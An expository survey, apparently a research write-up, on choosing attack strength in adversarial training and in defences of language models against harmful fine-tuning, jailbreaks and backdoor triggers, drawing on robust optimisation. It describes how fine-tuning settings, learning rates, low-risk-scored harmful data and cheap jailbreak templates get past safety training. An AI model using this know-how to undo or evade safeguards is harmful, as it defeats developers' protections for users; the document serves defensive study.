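PATCHER's developers also changed settings of the test attack other than the number of steps. The training attack used a learning rate of 0.00001. The next table gives the ASR, averaged over three test sets, for attacks with higher learning rates.

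| Attacker's learning rate | Plain safety training | PATCHER | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 51.1% | 20.9% | 30.2 points |
| 0.00002 | 57.3% | 44.7% | 12.6 points |
| 0.00005 | 79.9% | 64.4% | 15.5 points |
| 0.0001 | 70.2% | 59.1% | 11.1 points |

PATCHER held up against an attack many times longer than the one it trained against, but doubling the learning rate more than doubled its ASR and removed over half of its advantage. Describing this model as resistant to 2,000 steps of fine-tuning would be incomplete and rather misleading. Higher learning rates didn't always do more damage, as the highest did slightly less than the one below it.

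PATCHER was less sensitive to the share of harmful data. It gave clear protection at shares from 5% to 50%, and its ASR rose more gradually than the other methods' as the share went from zero to 20%. Its advantage over plain safety training held steady as the attack took more steps on the same dataset, but shrank as the dataset grew. PATCHER's developers suspect that training on a larger dataset follows a less predictable path, so the stored attack vectors resemble that path less.

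The content of the fine-tuning data mattered as much as the amount. When the harmful examples came from BeaverTails, as in training, PATCHER lowered the ASR on AdvBench by 38 points compared with plain safety training. The reduction was 33 points with harmful examples from a second dataset and 5 points with examples from a third. Replacing the maths problems in the harmless part of the data with general instructions cut PATCHER's average advantage from 30 points to 6, possibly because general instructions look more like the harmful examples and interfere more with the learned refusals.

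Which weights the attacker trains can matter more than the factors above. After plain safety training, attacks at the standard learning rate had an average success rate of 1.3% when the attacker trained only a small LoRA adapter, compared with 51.1% when the attacker trained all the weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four other defences, mostly on image models, in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*. They found that protection was closely tied to the attacker configuration simulated in training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists defences that hold across configurations as an open problem. Nguyen and colleagues make a related objection to alignment-stage defences in general, because these are fixed before release and so may not withstand unusually long attacks or high learning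 rates.

Simulated attacks can therefore differ from real ones in more than strength. Fine-tuning attacks vary in their number of steps, learning rate, share of harmful data, dataset and trainable weights, and a model can be over-protected in one of these and under-protected in another. A good forecast of an attacker's computing budget would narrow down the number of steps but not the data or the learning rate. A developer with spare compute could simulate one longer attack, as PATCHER's theorem supports, or several shorter ones with different data and learning rates, as TAR does in part. The diminishing gains after 300 steps and the sharp loss of protection at a doubled learning rate both favour several shorter attacks, but none of these experiments compares the two approaches with the same amount of compute.

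## Varying the strength instead of fixing it

A developer who cannot forecast attacks well might train at many strengths instead of one. Some methods choose a strength for each training example, some change it during training, and others draw it at random from a range. Most of these methods still require a guess, because the developer has to choose another setting, such as a range, a sampling distribution or a target loss, before any attacker appears.

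### A separate radius for each example

Early work on this idea used image classifiers. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) starts from the fact that images differ in how close they lie to another class. A change of 8 per pixel value can turn one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird into something that looks like a deer. A network that learns to answer "bird" for every image within that radius will get some real deer wrong. Other pictures still show the same animal after much larger changes, so a radius of 8 is needlessly small for them.

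Their method stores a radius ε_i for each training image and updates it once per epoch, which is one pass through the data. It first attacks the image at a slightly larger radius, ε_i + γ. If the network still gives the right answer, the larger radius becomes the candidate. If not, the method tries the current radius, and if the network fails there too, the candidate is ε_i − γ. The new radius moves part of the way to the candidate:

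$$\varepsilon_i^{\text{new}}=(1-\beta)\,\varepsilon_i+\beta\,\varepsilon_i^{\text{candidate}}$$

With illustrative values of ε_i = 8, γ = 2 and β = 0.1, the new radius is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 if the network withstands the attack at 10. If it fails at 10 but withstands 8, the radius stays at 8. If it fails at both, the radius falls to 7.8. If the network withstands the stronger attack every time, an image's radius takes 40 epochs to grow from 8 to 16. After each update, the network trains on the image attacked at the new radius, or on the unaltered image if it already misclassifies that image.

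The test measures what the current network can withstand, which is only a proxy for the distance to another class. An untrained network fails nearly every test, so its radii would shrink quickly. Balaji and colleagues therefore begin with a warm-up, usually ten epochs on CIFAR-10, that uses one radius for all images. On ResNet-18, skipping the warm-up raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.3% to 89.6% and lowered accuracy under attack from 41.2% to 38.1%. The developer therefore still has to choose a starting radius, and that choice affects the result.

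Compared with training at a fixed radius of 8, the method with warm-up was about 4 points more accurate on unaltered images and about 1 point less accurate under attack. It also did better than the trade-off curve that Balaji and colleagues got by training at every fixed radius from 1 to 8. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, they compared the method with training at a fixed radius of 16/255. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 network.

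| Attack strength | Fixed radius of 16/255 | Radius set per image |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 61.5% |
| 8/255 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 12/255 | 44.7% | 39.9% |
| 16/255 | 35.8% | 22.7% |

The per-image radii did better than the fixed radius against attacks up to 8/255 and worse from 12/255. A smaller fixed radius might have produced much the same pattern, but Balaji and colleagues did not train a model with one on ImageNet.

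Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, replace the search for each radius with a formula:

$$\varepsilon_i=\frac{8}{255}\,e^{\alpha d_i}$$

Here d_i is the probability the network gives the right class minus the highest probability it gives any wrong class. With α = 0.58, the paper's value for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a confidently classified image with d_i = 0.9 gets a radius of 13.5/255. An image on the decision boundary, where d_i = 0, gets 8/255, and a misclassified one with d_i = −0.5 gets 6/255.

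On a large network, standard training reached 86.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 51.9% against AutoAttack, a set of four strong attacks. The formula raised these to 86.8% and 54.2%. It also helped at attack strengths other than 8/255. Against a 20-step search, it raised accuracy by 2.6 points at 6/255 and 3.5 points at 12/255.

Not all of this gain comes from giving images different radii. Fakorede and colleagues train at 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs, while the standard network apparently trained at 8/255 throughout. At α = 0.1, their per-image radii all lie between 7.2/255 and 8.9/255, which is close to uniform. That network reached 88.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 51.7% against AutoAttack, so starting at 4/255 probably explains on its own why accuracy on unaltered images did not fall. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.58 then lowered that accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robustness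 by 2.5 points. A larger α also raises the average radius, because the network classifies most training images correctly. None of the comparisons uses a uniform radius with the same average.

Gains from adaptive radii can also disappear under a better attack. Fakorede and colleagues tested an earlier method called MMA, which looks for the shortest perturbation that changes each answer. It scored 57.1% against the 20-step search, slightly above standard training, but 44.5% against AutoAttack, more than 7 points below standard training.

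### Raising the strength as training proceeds

A curriculum starts with weak perturbations and moves to stronger ones. Large perturbations are hard to learn from at the start because the gradients can become small and leave the network stuck in a poor region. The 80 epochs at 4/255 are a simple two-stage curriculum. Fakorede and colleagues found that, with α at 0.58, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 84.4% to 86.9% and accuracy against AutoAttack by 0.3 points. Dynamic training varies the search for attacks instead of the radius, using rough attacks early on and ones closer to the worst case later. With both methods, the developer still chooses the final strength, which is the one the finished model has trained against.

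There is another reason to raise the strength, which is that a fixed radius can lose its effect. For a small ε, the loss under attack is roughly

$$L(\varepsilon)\approx L(0)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1$$

where the gradient measures how sharply the loss reacts to changes in the input. Suppose that early in training the unperturbed loss is 0.7 and each step of 1/255 adds 0.2. An attack at 8/255 then raises the loss to 2.3. Later, the unperturbed loss may be 0.3 and each step may add only 0.1, so the same attack raises it to 1.1. The radius has not changed, but the training examples have become much easier for the network.

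Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, connect this to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images starts to fall late in training. They compared a network saved at its most robust point with the same network at the end of training. The final version was slightly better against weak attacks but clearly worse against strong ones.

This problem is separate from strength mismatch. A developer can guess the attack strength exactly and still end up with a network that has stopped learning from perturbations of that size. The perturbations may also stay difficult throughout training, but the attacker may then use twice the radius. Developers can detect the loss of effect by attacking held-out images during training, but they can't detect a mismatch this way because it depends on the strength real attackers use.

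Yu and colleagues set a target loss ρ instead of a radius. For each image, they start at a radius of zero and increase it in small steps until the loss reaches ρ. If ρ is 1.5 in the example above, the loss reaches it at a radius of about 4/255 early in training and 12/255 later. With the usual loss for classifiers, a loss of 1.5 means the network gives the right class a probability of 22%.

A target loss also adapts to the size of the network. Yu and colleagues found that training at 40/255 made a small network fail to learn, while a wider one trained normally. They report gains in both accuracy and robustness. But the developer has to choose the target loss, ρ, and a maximum radius in case the search never reaches ρ. If ρ is very high, every search runs to the maximum and the method becomes ordinary adversarial training at that radius. If ρ is zero, no image needs a perturbation, so the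 network gets no robustness training.

### Drawing the strength from a range

Multi-strength training uses several fixed strengths, and random-radius training draws a new one for each example or step. Both minimise an average of the worst-case loss R(θ, ε) defined earlier:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim q}\big[R(\theta,\varepsilon)\big]$$

The sampling distribution q determines how much each strength counts, and choosing q can have nearly the same effect as choosing a fixed strength. In the example of the seventeen-feature classifier, suppose that 80% of the inputs are unattacked and 20% are attacked at strength 0.5. The linear classifier with the best average accuracy then gives each weak feature about 0.12 times the weight of the strong one, and training at a fixed strength of 0.2 gives almost the same ratio, 0.125. If half of the inputs are attacked at 0.5, the best weight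 for the weak features is close to zero, as it is when training at a fixed strength of 0.3.

So each distribution leads to nearly the same classifier as some single strength, and picking the wrong distribution is the same mistake as picking the wrong radius. This classifier is unusually rigid because it can adjust only the balance between strong and weak features. A neural network can treat different inputs differently, so it may gain more from training at several strengths. But when two strengths call for different answers, it still has to do worse at one to do better at the other. Choosing q well requires estimating how likely each attack strength is.

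### Preserving part of the reward

The most direct comparison of fixed, random and adaptive strengths comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) point out that a perturbation's effect depends on when it occurs. They give the example of an agent that can recover from badly distorted observations on open ground but falls when the same distortion occurs on a narrow bridge. If the only route to the goal crosses the bridge, strong perturbations there leave the agent with nothing to learn from.

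They therefore set a separate strength η for each state, meaning each situation the agent may be in. A network estimates the agent's total future reward, called the return, for different strengths. The allowed strength is the largest one that satisfies

$$Q(s,\eta)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{worst}}(s)+\alpha\,Q_{\text{none}}(s)$$

Q(s, η) is the expected return if a perturbation of size η occurs now in state s and later perturbations follow the rule. Q_none is the expected return without perturbations, and Q_worst is the expected return when every perturbation has the maximum size η_B. Q(s, η) must exceed Q_worst by at least a share α of the gap between Q_none and Q_worst.

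Suppose the agent's expected return is 1,000 without perturbations and 200 at the maximum strength of 0.3. With α = 0.6, the return must be at least 200 + 0.6 × 800 = 680. The program tests 40 strengths, starting at 0.3, with each three quarters of the one before. If the predicted returns at 0.3, 0.225 and 0.169 are 450, 590 and 700, it picks 0.169. It then draws the strength it applies from an exponential distribution with 99% of its mass below 0.169. The average draw is about 0.037, so most training perturbations are far weaker than 0.169.

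Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They continued training a trained agent for 30 million steps with attacks on its observations, then attacked it at several strengths. Agents trained at one constant strength did well at that strength and poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained with strengths drawn uniformly between zero and a maximum were robust over a wider range. The reward-preserving agent with α = 0.6 did better still, and also earned more reward without attacks.

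Schott and colleagues say that this agent had the highest return against their main attack at every strength above zero. But in their appendix, which covers three kinds of attack, they report that agents trained specifically for the conditions did slightly better at some strengths, though these agents did worse without an attack or against stronger ones. A developer who knew the attack strength in advance would therefore have some reason to prefer a specialised agent.

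The experiment used one simulated task and three training runs per setting, and the results are shown as plotted curves, so small differences between agents are uncertain. The appendix reports tests only at strengths up to 0.2, while training allowed perturbations up to 0.5. This is good evidence that an adaptive strength can cover a range better than uniform sampling, but it provides little evidence about attacks stronger than that range.

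The developer has to set α, the maximum η_B that defines the worst case, and a higher cap on the random draws. Schott and colleagues chose all three by grid search. α also determines how much ordinary performance the agent gives up. When the rule's limit is nearly exact, the agent prefers a safer action only if its worst-case gain is more than α/(1−α) times its loss in normal conditions. That factor is 1.5 at α = 0.6 and about 0.43 at α = 0.3.

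### Limiting the change in meaning

Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, try to limit the change in meaning instead of the distance, in a version of LAT that makes language models less sensitive to paraphrasing. The inner search looks for the largest change δ to the hidden activations that leaves the model's loss on the correct answer almost the same:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad |J_\delta-J_0|\le\varepsilon$$

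J₀ is the loss without the perturbation and J_δ the loss with it. Here ε is a margin on the loss, so a large δ is allowed if it does no harm. The usual step of pulling δ back inside a ball doesn't work for this kind of limit. Fu and Barez use a Lagrange multiplier λ, an adjustable penalty, and the search minimises

$$-\|\delta\|+\lambda\big(|J_\delta-J_0|-\varepsilon\big)$$

If J₀ is 1.20, ε is 0.05 and a perturbation raises the loss to 1.30, the change of 0.10 exceeds the limit. The program then raises λ, and the next updates to δ put more weight on reducing the loss. When the loss is 1.22, the change is within the limit, so λ falls and δ can grow.

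The reason for this limit is that a paraphrase shouldn't make the correct answer much less likely. But a perturbation can also raise the loss because the model handles a harmless rewording badly, and those are the cases that robust training most needs to find. The problem would be worse for jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak makes refusal much less likely, so the limit would exclude it even if the request's meaning hadn't changed. To replace the norm in safety training, the method would need a measure of meaning that doesn't depend on how well the model performs.

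Fu and Barez tested models on paraphrased requests rather than attacks. They wrote ten paraphrases for each of 100 requests, measured how often a grader preferred the model's answer to GPT-4's, and used the worst result for each request. On Llama-3-8B, this worst-case win rate was 1.44% after ordinary fine-tuning, 2.04% after LAT with a norm limit and 1.99% after LAT with a limit on loss. On Mistral-7B, the rates were 0.01%, 1.38% and 1.59%. The differences between the two limits are too small to favour either. In a separate table, the method's worst-case rate on Llama-3-8B is 4.98%, so the results vary more between experiments than between the two limits.

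In the same table, removing the constraint lowered the worst-case rate from 4.98% to 1.56%. The exact margin seems to matter less than having the constraint, because δ grew steadily during the search whether ε was 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. The number of search steps may therefore control the size of the perturbation more than ε does. The developer also has to choose the layer and the share of examples to perturb. Training only on perturbed examples lowered the average win rate from 17.9% to 11.4%.

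### Adjusting robustness after training

A developer can also postpone the choice. One way is to sample a perturbation strength for each training example and give that number to the model as an extra input. Whoever runs the model can then raise or lower this number without retraining.

A developer can do this exactly with the seventeen-feature classifier by storing the class means and recalculating the best weights for any strength. If attacks at strength 0.5 begin while the classifier is set to 0.2, switching to 0.3 gains 15.5 points on attacked inputs but loses 8.3 points on all others, so the developer would want to switch back when the attacks stop.

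This helps only if the operator notices an attack in time, and the first successful attacks may already have done damage by then. A company could also use different settings for different customers, with less protection for people it has vetted. An open release removes these advantages, since anyone with the weights can choose the lowest setting. In any release, a setting above the range of strengths used in training may have no useful effect.

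### Tightening the constraint when fine-tuning looks risky

When a company fine-tunes its model for a customer, it can inspect the training data as they arrive. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, use this to adjust how closely the model must stay to its original version. Each batch of examples gets a risk score s_t between 0 and 1, and the training loss is

$$L_t=(1-\beta_t)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta_t\,L_{\text{KL}},\qquad \beta_t=\beta_{\min}+(\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s_t$$

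L_task trains the model on the customer's examples, and L_KL grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the original model. If β_min is 0.1 and β_max is 0.9, a batch with a risk of 0.05 gets a β_t of 0.14, and the model learns from it with little restraint. A batch with a risk of 0.9 gets a β_t of 0.82, so most of the loss keeps the model close to the original.

The score can come from a second language model that grades the answers, or from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before the model starts to answer. Goel and colleagues found that such classifiers separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.9 for every model family they tried (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

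Fine-tuning five models on 300 harmful examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) to about 97% without a constraint. The models were also trained to adopt an "absolutely obedient" persona and given a backdoor with a trigger phrase. The table shows the ASR with a fixed constraint, then with the risk-adjusted one.

| Model | Harmful examples | Obedient persona | Backdoor with trigger | Backdoor without trigger |
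|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.3% → 1.7% | 12.0% → 8.0% | 9.3% → 8.0% | 8.0% → 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.3% → 3.7% | 2.7% → 0.8% | 21.0% → 3.7% | 6.7% → 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.7% → 6.7% | 1.0% → 3.5% | 42.3% → 7.0% | 8.0% → 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% → 5.7% | 20.2% → 16.0% | 46.0% → 13.0% | 11.0% → 12.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 14.0% → 9.1% | 16.5% → 15.8% | 44.3% → 18.0% | 2.0% → 12.7% |

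The adjusted constraint usually did better, with by far the largest gains against the backdoor trigger. The fixed one matched or beat it in four of the twenty comparisons, once by more than 10 points. The first column is a weak test of adaptation because every example is harmful. A good risk score would stay high throughout, so a fixed constraint of the same high strength should work about as well. Adjusting to risk should help most when a customer's data contains both harmful and harmless examples.

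Like other defences that act during fine-tuning, this one cannot protect downloaded weights, because an attacker can leave out L_KL. Even on a hosted service, attackers can look for harmful examples that receive a low risk score, because those get the loosest constraint. The developer also has to choose β_min and β_max, the weakest and strongest constraints a batch can receive.

### How hard the remaining choice is

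Replacing one setting with another can still be worthwhile if the new one is easier to get right. Some evidence suggests that α is easier, because a moderate error in it does fairly little harm. In the experiments of Schott and colleagues, every α from 0.3 to 0.7 gave good results across the tested range, while each constant strength worked well only near its own value. In those of Fakorede and colleagues, raising α from 0.5 to 0.85 changed accuracy against AutoAttack by about half a point and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2.3 points.

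A relative setting may also carry over to new data better than a radius. With standard adversarial training, Fakorede and colleagues chose similar values of α for three image datasets: 0.58, 0.55 and 0.50. But with TRADES the values were 0.42, 0.40 and 0.15, so a developer who changes the training method may need to tune α again.

These tests measure how much harm a wrong α does when the attack strength is roughly as expected. Fakorede and colleagues chose α mainly by accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255, and their formula multiplies that same radius. If real attacks came at 16/255, both the multiplier and the base radius might be wrong. A developer using the formula on a language model's embeddings would first have to choose a base radius, just as they would have to choose a fixed strength.

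## Estimating how strong attacks will be

A developer who lets the training strength vary still has to supply some number that describes attacks nobody has seen. Planners in logistics, finance and engineering have a similar problem when they commit to a schedule or portfolio before they know demand or prices. In robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics that deals with such decisions, the planner specifies a set of possible cases, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the best decision that works for all of them. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) lists the basic assumptions, which are that the planner decides before the data are known, is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the set, and tolerates no failure there. The size of the set corresponds to the training strength.

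### Box, ellipsoidal and budgeted sets

Suppose a planner has to book working hours for 100 tasks. Each should take 20 hours but may take up to 2 hours more or less. The error on task i is 2ζ_i hours, where ζ_i is between −1 and 1. A box uncertainty set allows every ζ_i to equal 1 at once, so the planner reserves 200 extra hours and never runs out.

If the errors are unrelated, though, all 100 tasks will almost never overrun by the full amount together. Two smaller sets use this fact. Each keeps every ζ_i between −1 and 1 and adds a limit on their combined size:

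$$\text{ellipsoidal: }\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\zeta_i^2}\le\Omega,\quad p=e^{-\Omega^2/2}\qquad\quad\text{budgeted: }\textstyle\sum_i|\zeta_i|\le\Gamma,\quad p=e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

Here n is the number of uncertain quantities, and p is an upper limit on the probability that the plan fails. The budget Γ is roughly the number of tasks that may go fully wrong while the rest run to plan. Bertsimas and Sim, who proposed the budgeted set in 2004, called what a planner gives up for protection the "price of robustness". In this example, this is the reserve of 2Γ hours.

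| Accepted probability of running out | Budget Γ | Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21.5 | 43 hours |
| 5% | 24.5 | 49 hours |
| 1% | 30.3 | 61 hours |
| 0.1% | 37.2 | 74 hours |
| 0 (box set) | 100 | 200 hours |

Accepting a 1% risk cuts the reserve by more than two thirds. The formula is also conservative. If each error were equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2 hours, about 27 hours would be enough for a 1% risk. Bertsimas and Sim proved a tighter bound, which gives a reserve closer to that figure.

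The ellipsoidal set gives the same reserve as the budgeted set when all tasks are equally uncertain, and a smaller one when they differ. If ten tasks could overrun by 11 hours and ninety by 1 hour, a 1% risk would require a reserve of about 130 hours with the budgeted set and 109 with the ellipsoidal one. The budgeted set is easier to compute with, because a linear problem stays linear.

These savings depend on having many errors that can cancel. At a 1% risk, the budgeted set saves nothing with nine tasks or fewer, because the formula gives a Γ at least as large as the number of tasks, n. A training strength is a single number, so n is 1 and the formula gives a Γ of 3, three times the largest possible error. The planner must then guard against the whole range. Describing a fine-tuning attack by its steps, learning rate, harmful share, dataset and trainable weights raises n only to five,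 which is still too few for any saving.

### Sizing a set from data

With past data, the planner can also treat the probabilities themselves as uncertain. Suppose a company has logged 200 attacks and graded 140 as weak, 50 as moderate and 10 as strong. The observed shares p̂_i are 70%, 25% and 5%, but the true shares p_i may differ. One of the sets that Gorissen and colleagues describe contains every distribution with

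$$N\sum_{i}\frac{(p_i-\hat p_i)^2}{\hat p_i}\ \le\ \chi^2_{k-1;\,0.95}$$

N is the number of observations and k is the number of grades. The right-hand side is the 95th percentile of a chi-squared distribution, which is 5.99 for three grades. When N is large, the set contains the true shares with a probability of about 95%. In this example, the largest share of strong attacks in the set is 8.8%. With 2,000 observations in the same proportions, it would be 6.2%. The developer then picks the decision with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. This is called distributionally robust optimisation.

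This lets the developer set the radius using statistics instead of judgement, but it works poorly for attacks that have never occurred. If the log contains no strong attacks, p̂_i is zero for their grade, and the formula excludes any distribution that gives them a positive probability. The choice of grades would then determine the result.

Gorissen and colleagues also warn that people often make the mistake of choosing a set that contains the true data 95% of the time in order to get a plan that works 95% of the time. With ten independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1, such a set needs a radius of 4.28, but a radius of 1.64 is enough for the plan to work that often. Many cases outside the set are harmless because their errors point in a helpful direction. Gorissen and colleagues' numerical example overstates this effect because, for a set that contains the errors half the time,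 it uses the square of the radius, 9.3, instead of the radius itself, about 3.06. The example gives a failure probability of about 7 in 10²¹, but with the correct radius the plan fails about once in 900 cases. With only one uncertain number, the 95% radii are 1.96 for the set and 1.64 for the plan, so a developer choosing a single training strength gains little from the correction.

The remaining way to set the size is to try several and compare how they perform. Wiebe, Cecílio and Misener (2018) do this in *Data-driven optimization of processes with degrading equipment* for the maintenance of machines that wear out at random rates. Maintaining a machine too early (over-protection) wastes money, and maintaining it too late (under-protection) risks a breakdown. They use a box uncertainty set whose width depends on one percentile, α, of the known distribution of wear.

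Suppose a machine wears by 1 unit a day on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and fails at 20 units. If α is 5%, the plan assumes 1.33 units of wear a day and schedules maintenance after 15 days, when the chance that the machine has already failed is almost zero. The plan is cautious because it assumes the same high rate every day, whereas days of high and low wear tend to cancel out. Raising α to 29% moves maintenance to day 18, with a failure chance of about 1%. The value of α is therefore a poor guide to the real risk. Wiebe and colleagues estimate that risk by simulating thousands of wear histories, and search for the α that best balances the costs. Cross-validation, which Tanner and colleagues recommended for choosing a training strength, applies the same idea to held-out data.

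### Why an attacker breaks the guarantees

The probability guarantees for the ellipsoidal and budgeted sets require errors that are independent, average zero and stay within known bounds. Gorissen and colleagues note that if the planner knows only the bounds, the box is the only set that gives any guarantee. The simulations in the maintenance example rely on a similar assumption, that daily wear follows the same distribution whenever operating conditions are the same.

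An attacker violates all of these assumptions. If one person controlled the 100 tasks and wanted the plan to fail, they would make every task overrun by 2 hours, and a reserve of 61 hours would always run out instead of 1% of the time. The sixteen weak features in the earlier classifier example fail in the same way.

An attacker who knows the training strength can also respond by choosing a stronger attack, whereas a machine doesn't wear faster in response to its maintenance schedule. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences this way in 2025. The original tests of those defences had used attacks that existed before the defences did.

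A log of past attacks is a biased sample of what attackers can do. An attacker who succeeds with a 20-token suffix has no reason to try 100 tokens, so the log records the strength needed to break the old model rather than the strength available to the attackers. If a developer sets the training strength at the 95th percentile of the log, the same attackers may be capable of much stronger attacks the following week.

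### What a prior over attack strength buys

A developer who has no reliable frequencies may still have beliefs. A prior is a probability distribution that expresses such beliefs before the evidence arrives. Qian, Wang and Wen (2015), in *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty*, discuss a standard cost function from inventory planning that fits the problem well. A newspaper seller who orders too many papers loses money on each unsold copy, and one who orders too few loses a sale on each missing copy. With a training strength s and an attack strength a, the cost is

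$$c_{\text{over}}\,\max(s-a,0)+c_{\text{under}}\,\max(a-s,0)$$

Consider raising s by one small unit. If the attack turns out weaker than s, the unit was wasted and costs c_over. If the attack turns out stronger, the unit saves c_under. With F(s) as the prior probability that the attack is no stronger than s, raising s pays as long as c_under(1 − F(s)) is greater than c_over F(s). The best training strength is therefore where

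$$F(s)=\frac{c_{\text{under}}}{c_{\text{under}}+c_{\text{over}}}$$

If each unit of under-protection causes nine times the loss of a unit of over-protection, the right-hand side is 0.9, and the developer should train at the 90th percentile of the prior. The table shows the expected losses for a uniform prior over strengths from 0 to 10, with c_over = 1 and c_under = 9.

| Training strength | Cost of over-protection | Cost of under-protection | Total |
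|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 11.25 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 3.20 | 1.80 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 4.05 | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.0 |

A developer who assumed a cost ratio of 4 to 1 would train at 8, which would add only 0.5 to the average loss even though the assumed ratio was too low by more than half. Misjudging the range of attacks adds far more. If attacks are spread evenly from 0 to 20, training at 9 gives an average loss of about 29, while training at 18, the best choice, gives 9. A developer with limited time should therefore spend it on estimating the upper end of the prior rather than on refining the cost ratio.

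For a 9 to 1 ratio, the lowest achievable expected loss equals the average strength of the strongest tenth of attacks minus the average strength of all attacks. The first term is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages over the worst share of cases. In the table, the difference is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. A prior with a long upper tail therefore leads to a high expected loss even if the developer chooses the best perturbation strength.

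The prior must also include inputs that nobody attacks, because over-protection makes the model less useful on those too. If one input in five comes from an attacker, 80% of the prior sits at strength zero, and the 90th percentile of all inputs is the median of the attacks, or 5 in this example. If one input in twenty comes from an attacker, the 90th percentile is zero, so a 9 to 1 ratio no longer justifies any robust training, while at 99 to 1 the best strength is 8. Attackers are probably a small share of the users of most hosted models, so a high training strength is justified only if harmful answers are many times worse than lost usefulness.

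Developers may disagree about the prior. Qian and colleagues handle this with two measures of risk, one for the outcome under a given distribution and another for uncertainty about which distribution is right. For example, a developer might believe with 80% probability that attack strengths range from 0 to 10 and with 20% probability that they range from 0 to 20. If every input is again attacked and the cost ratio is 9 to 1, averaging over both beliefs gives a training strength of 10. Guarding against whichever range is worse gives 15.5. Requiring only that the expected cost be low with 75% probability gives 9, because the developer can then ignore the less likely range. With the same data and costs, the choice of rule can change the training strength by more than half.

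### Harm with a threshold

Linear costs imply that an attack slightly stronger than the training strength does slight harm. For a jailbreak or a fine-tuning attack this is often wrong, because once the model gives dangerous instructions, the harm is the same whether the attacker barely succeeded or succeeded easily. Suppose that any successful attack costs H and that each unit of training strength costs c. The expected cost is

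$$c\,s+H\,\big(1-F(s)\big)$$

Training against another unit of strength is now worthwhile only if enough attacks are likely to have strengths within that unit. If attack strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each added unit stops another tenth of the attacks. The best training strength is then 10 if H is more than ten times c, and 0 if it is less.

Real attackers may instead fall into groups. If 90% can reach a strength of 1 and 10% can reach 8, training at 4 costs more than training at 1 and stops no additional attackers. With c = 1, the sensible choices are 0, 1 and 8, and 8 is best when H exceeds 70. Under the linear rule at 9 to 1, every strength from 1 to 8 would do equally well. When harm has a threshold, the developer needs to know how strong each group is, which a single percentile doesn't show.

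### An attacker who responds to the choice

The quantile rule assumes that attack strength does not depend on what the developer does. But an attacker who can measure the defence will use just enough strength to get past it, if they can reach that strength. The prior should then be over the maximum strength attackers can reach. If these maximums are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the developer trains at 5, half of the attackers can still succeed, but every successful attack in the log will have a strength just above 5. A developer who used the log to predict future attacks would retrain at 5.1 or 5.2, and the next month's successful attacks would be just above the new level.

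Attackers who respond to the defense can also make the problem easier, because stronger attacks cost them more. If success is worth $600 to an attacker and each unit of strength costs $100, a training strength slightly above 6 makes the attack not worth attempting, even if the attacker could afford a strength of 10. Training beyond that point doesn't help further against attackers with the same incentives.

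Making one attack harder doesn't deter attackers who have an easier one. In the 2026 tests by Ehghaghi and colleagues, ready-made jailbreak templates reached a 50% success rate with about a thirteenth of the computation that the GCG suffix search needed. Doubling the computation GCG needs on such a model would deter almost no attackers. Deterrence depends on the training strength against the easiest attack, and raising strength elsewhere brings the drawbacks of over-protection without preventing any attack.

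### Forecasting strength from tests

Developers can reduce the guesswork by measuring attack success at small budgets and extrapolating to larger ones. The simplest case is an attacker who repeats an attempt. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 tries succeed 63% of the time and 500 tries more than 99% of the time. But a measured success rate of 1% can also mean that one harmful request in ten has a 10% chance per try and the rest never work. Then 100 tries succeed on only about 10% of requests. Testing each request once can't distinguish the two cases, but testing each 20 times would show at least one success on about 18% of requests in the first case and 9% in the second.

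Finding no successful attacks in testing is also weak evidence that future attacks will fail. A developer who runs 300 independent attempts and sees no success can be 95% confident only that the success rate per attempt is below 1%. At a 1% rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts is still more likely than not to succeed at least once. To rule out a determined attacker by sampling alone, the developer needs to run many more tests than the attacker will make attempts, unless the developer knows how success grows with effort.

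That growth is regular within one type of attack but much less regular across types. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the link between suffix length and success held for GCG but not consistently for other suffix searches. Tests with short suffixes, which take little compute, can therefore help predict how well longer suffixes from the same search will work, but they are little help in predicting the success of attacks that rewrite the request.

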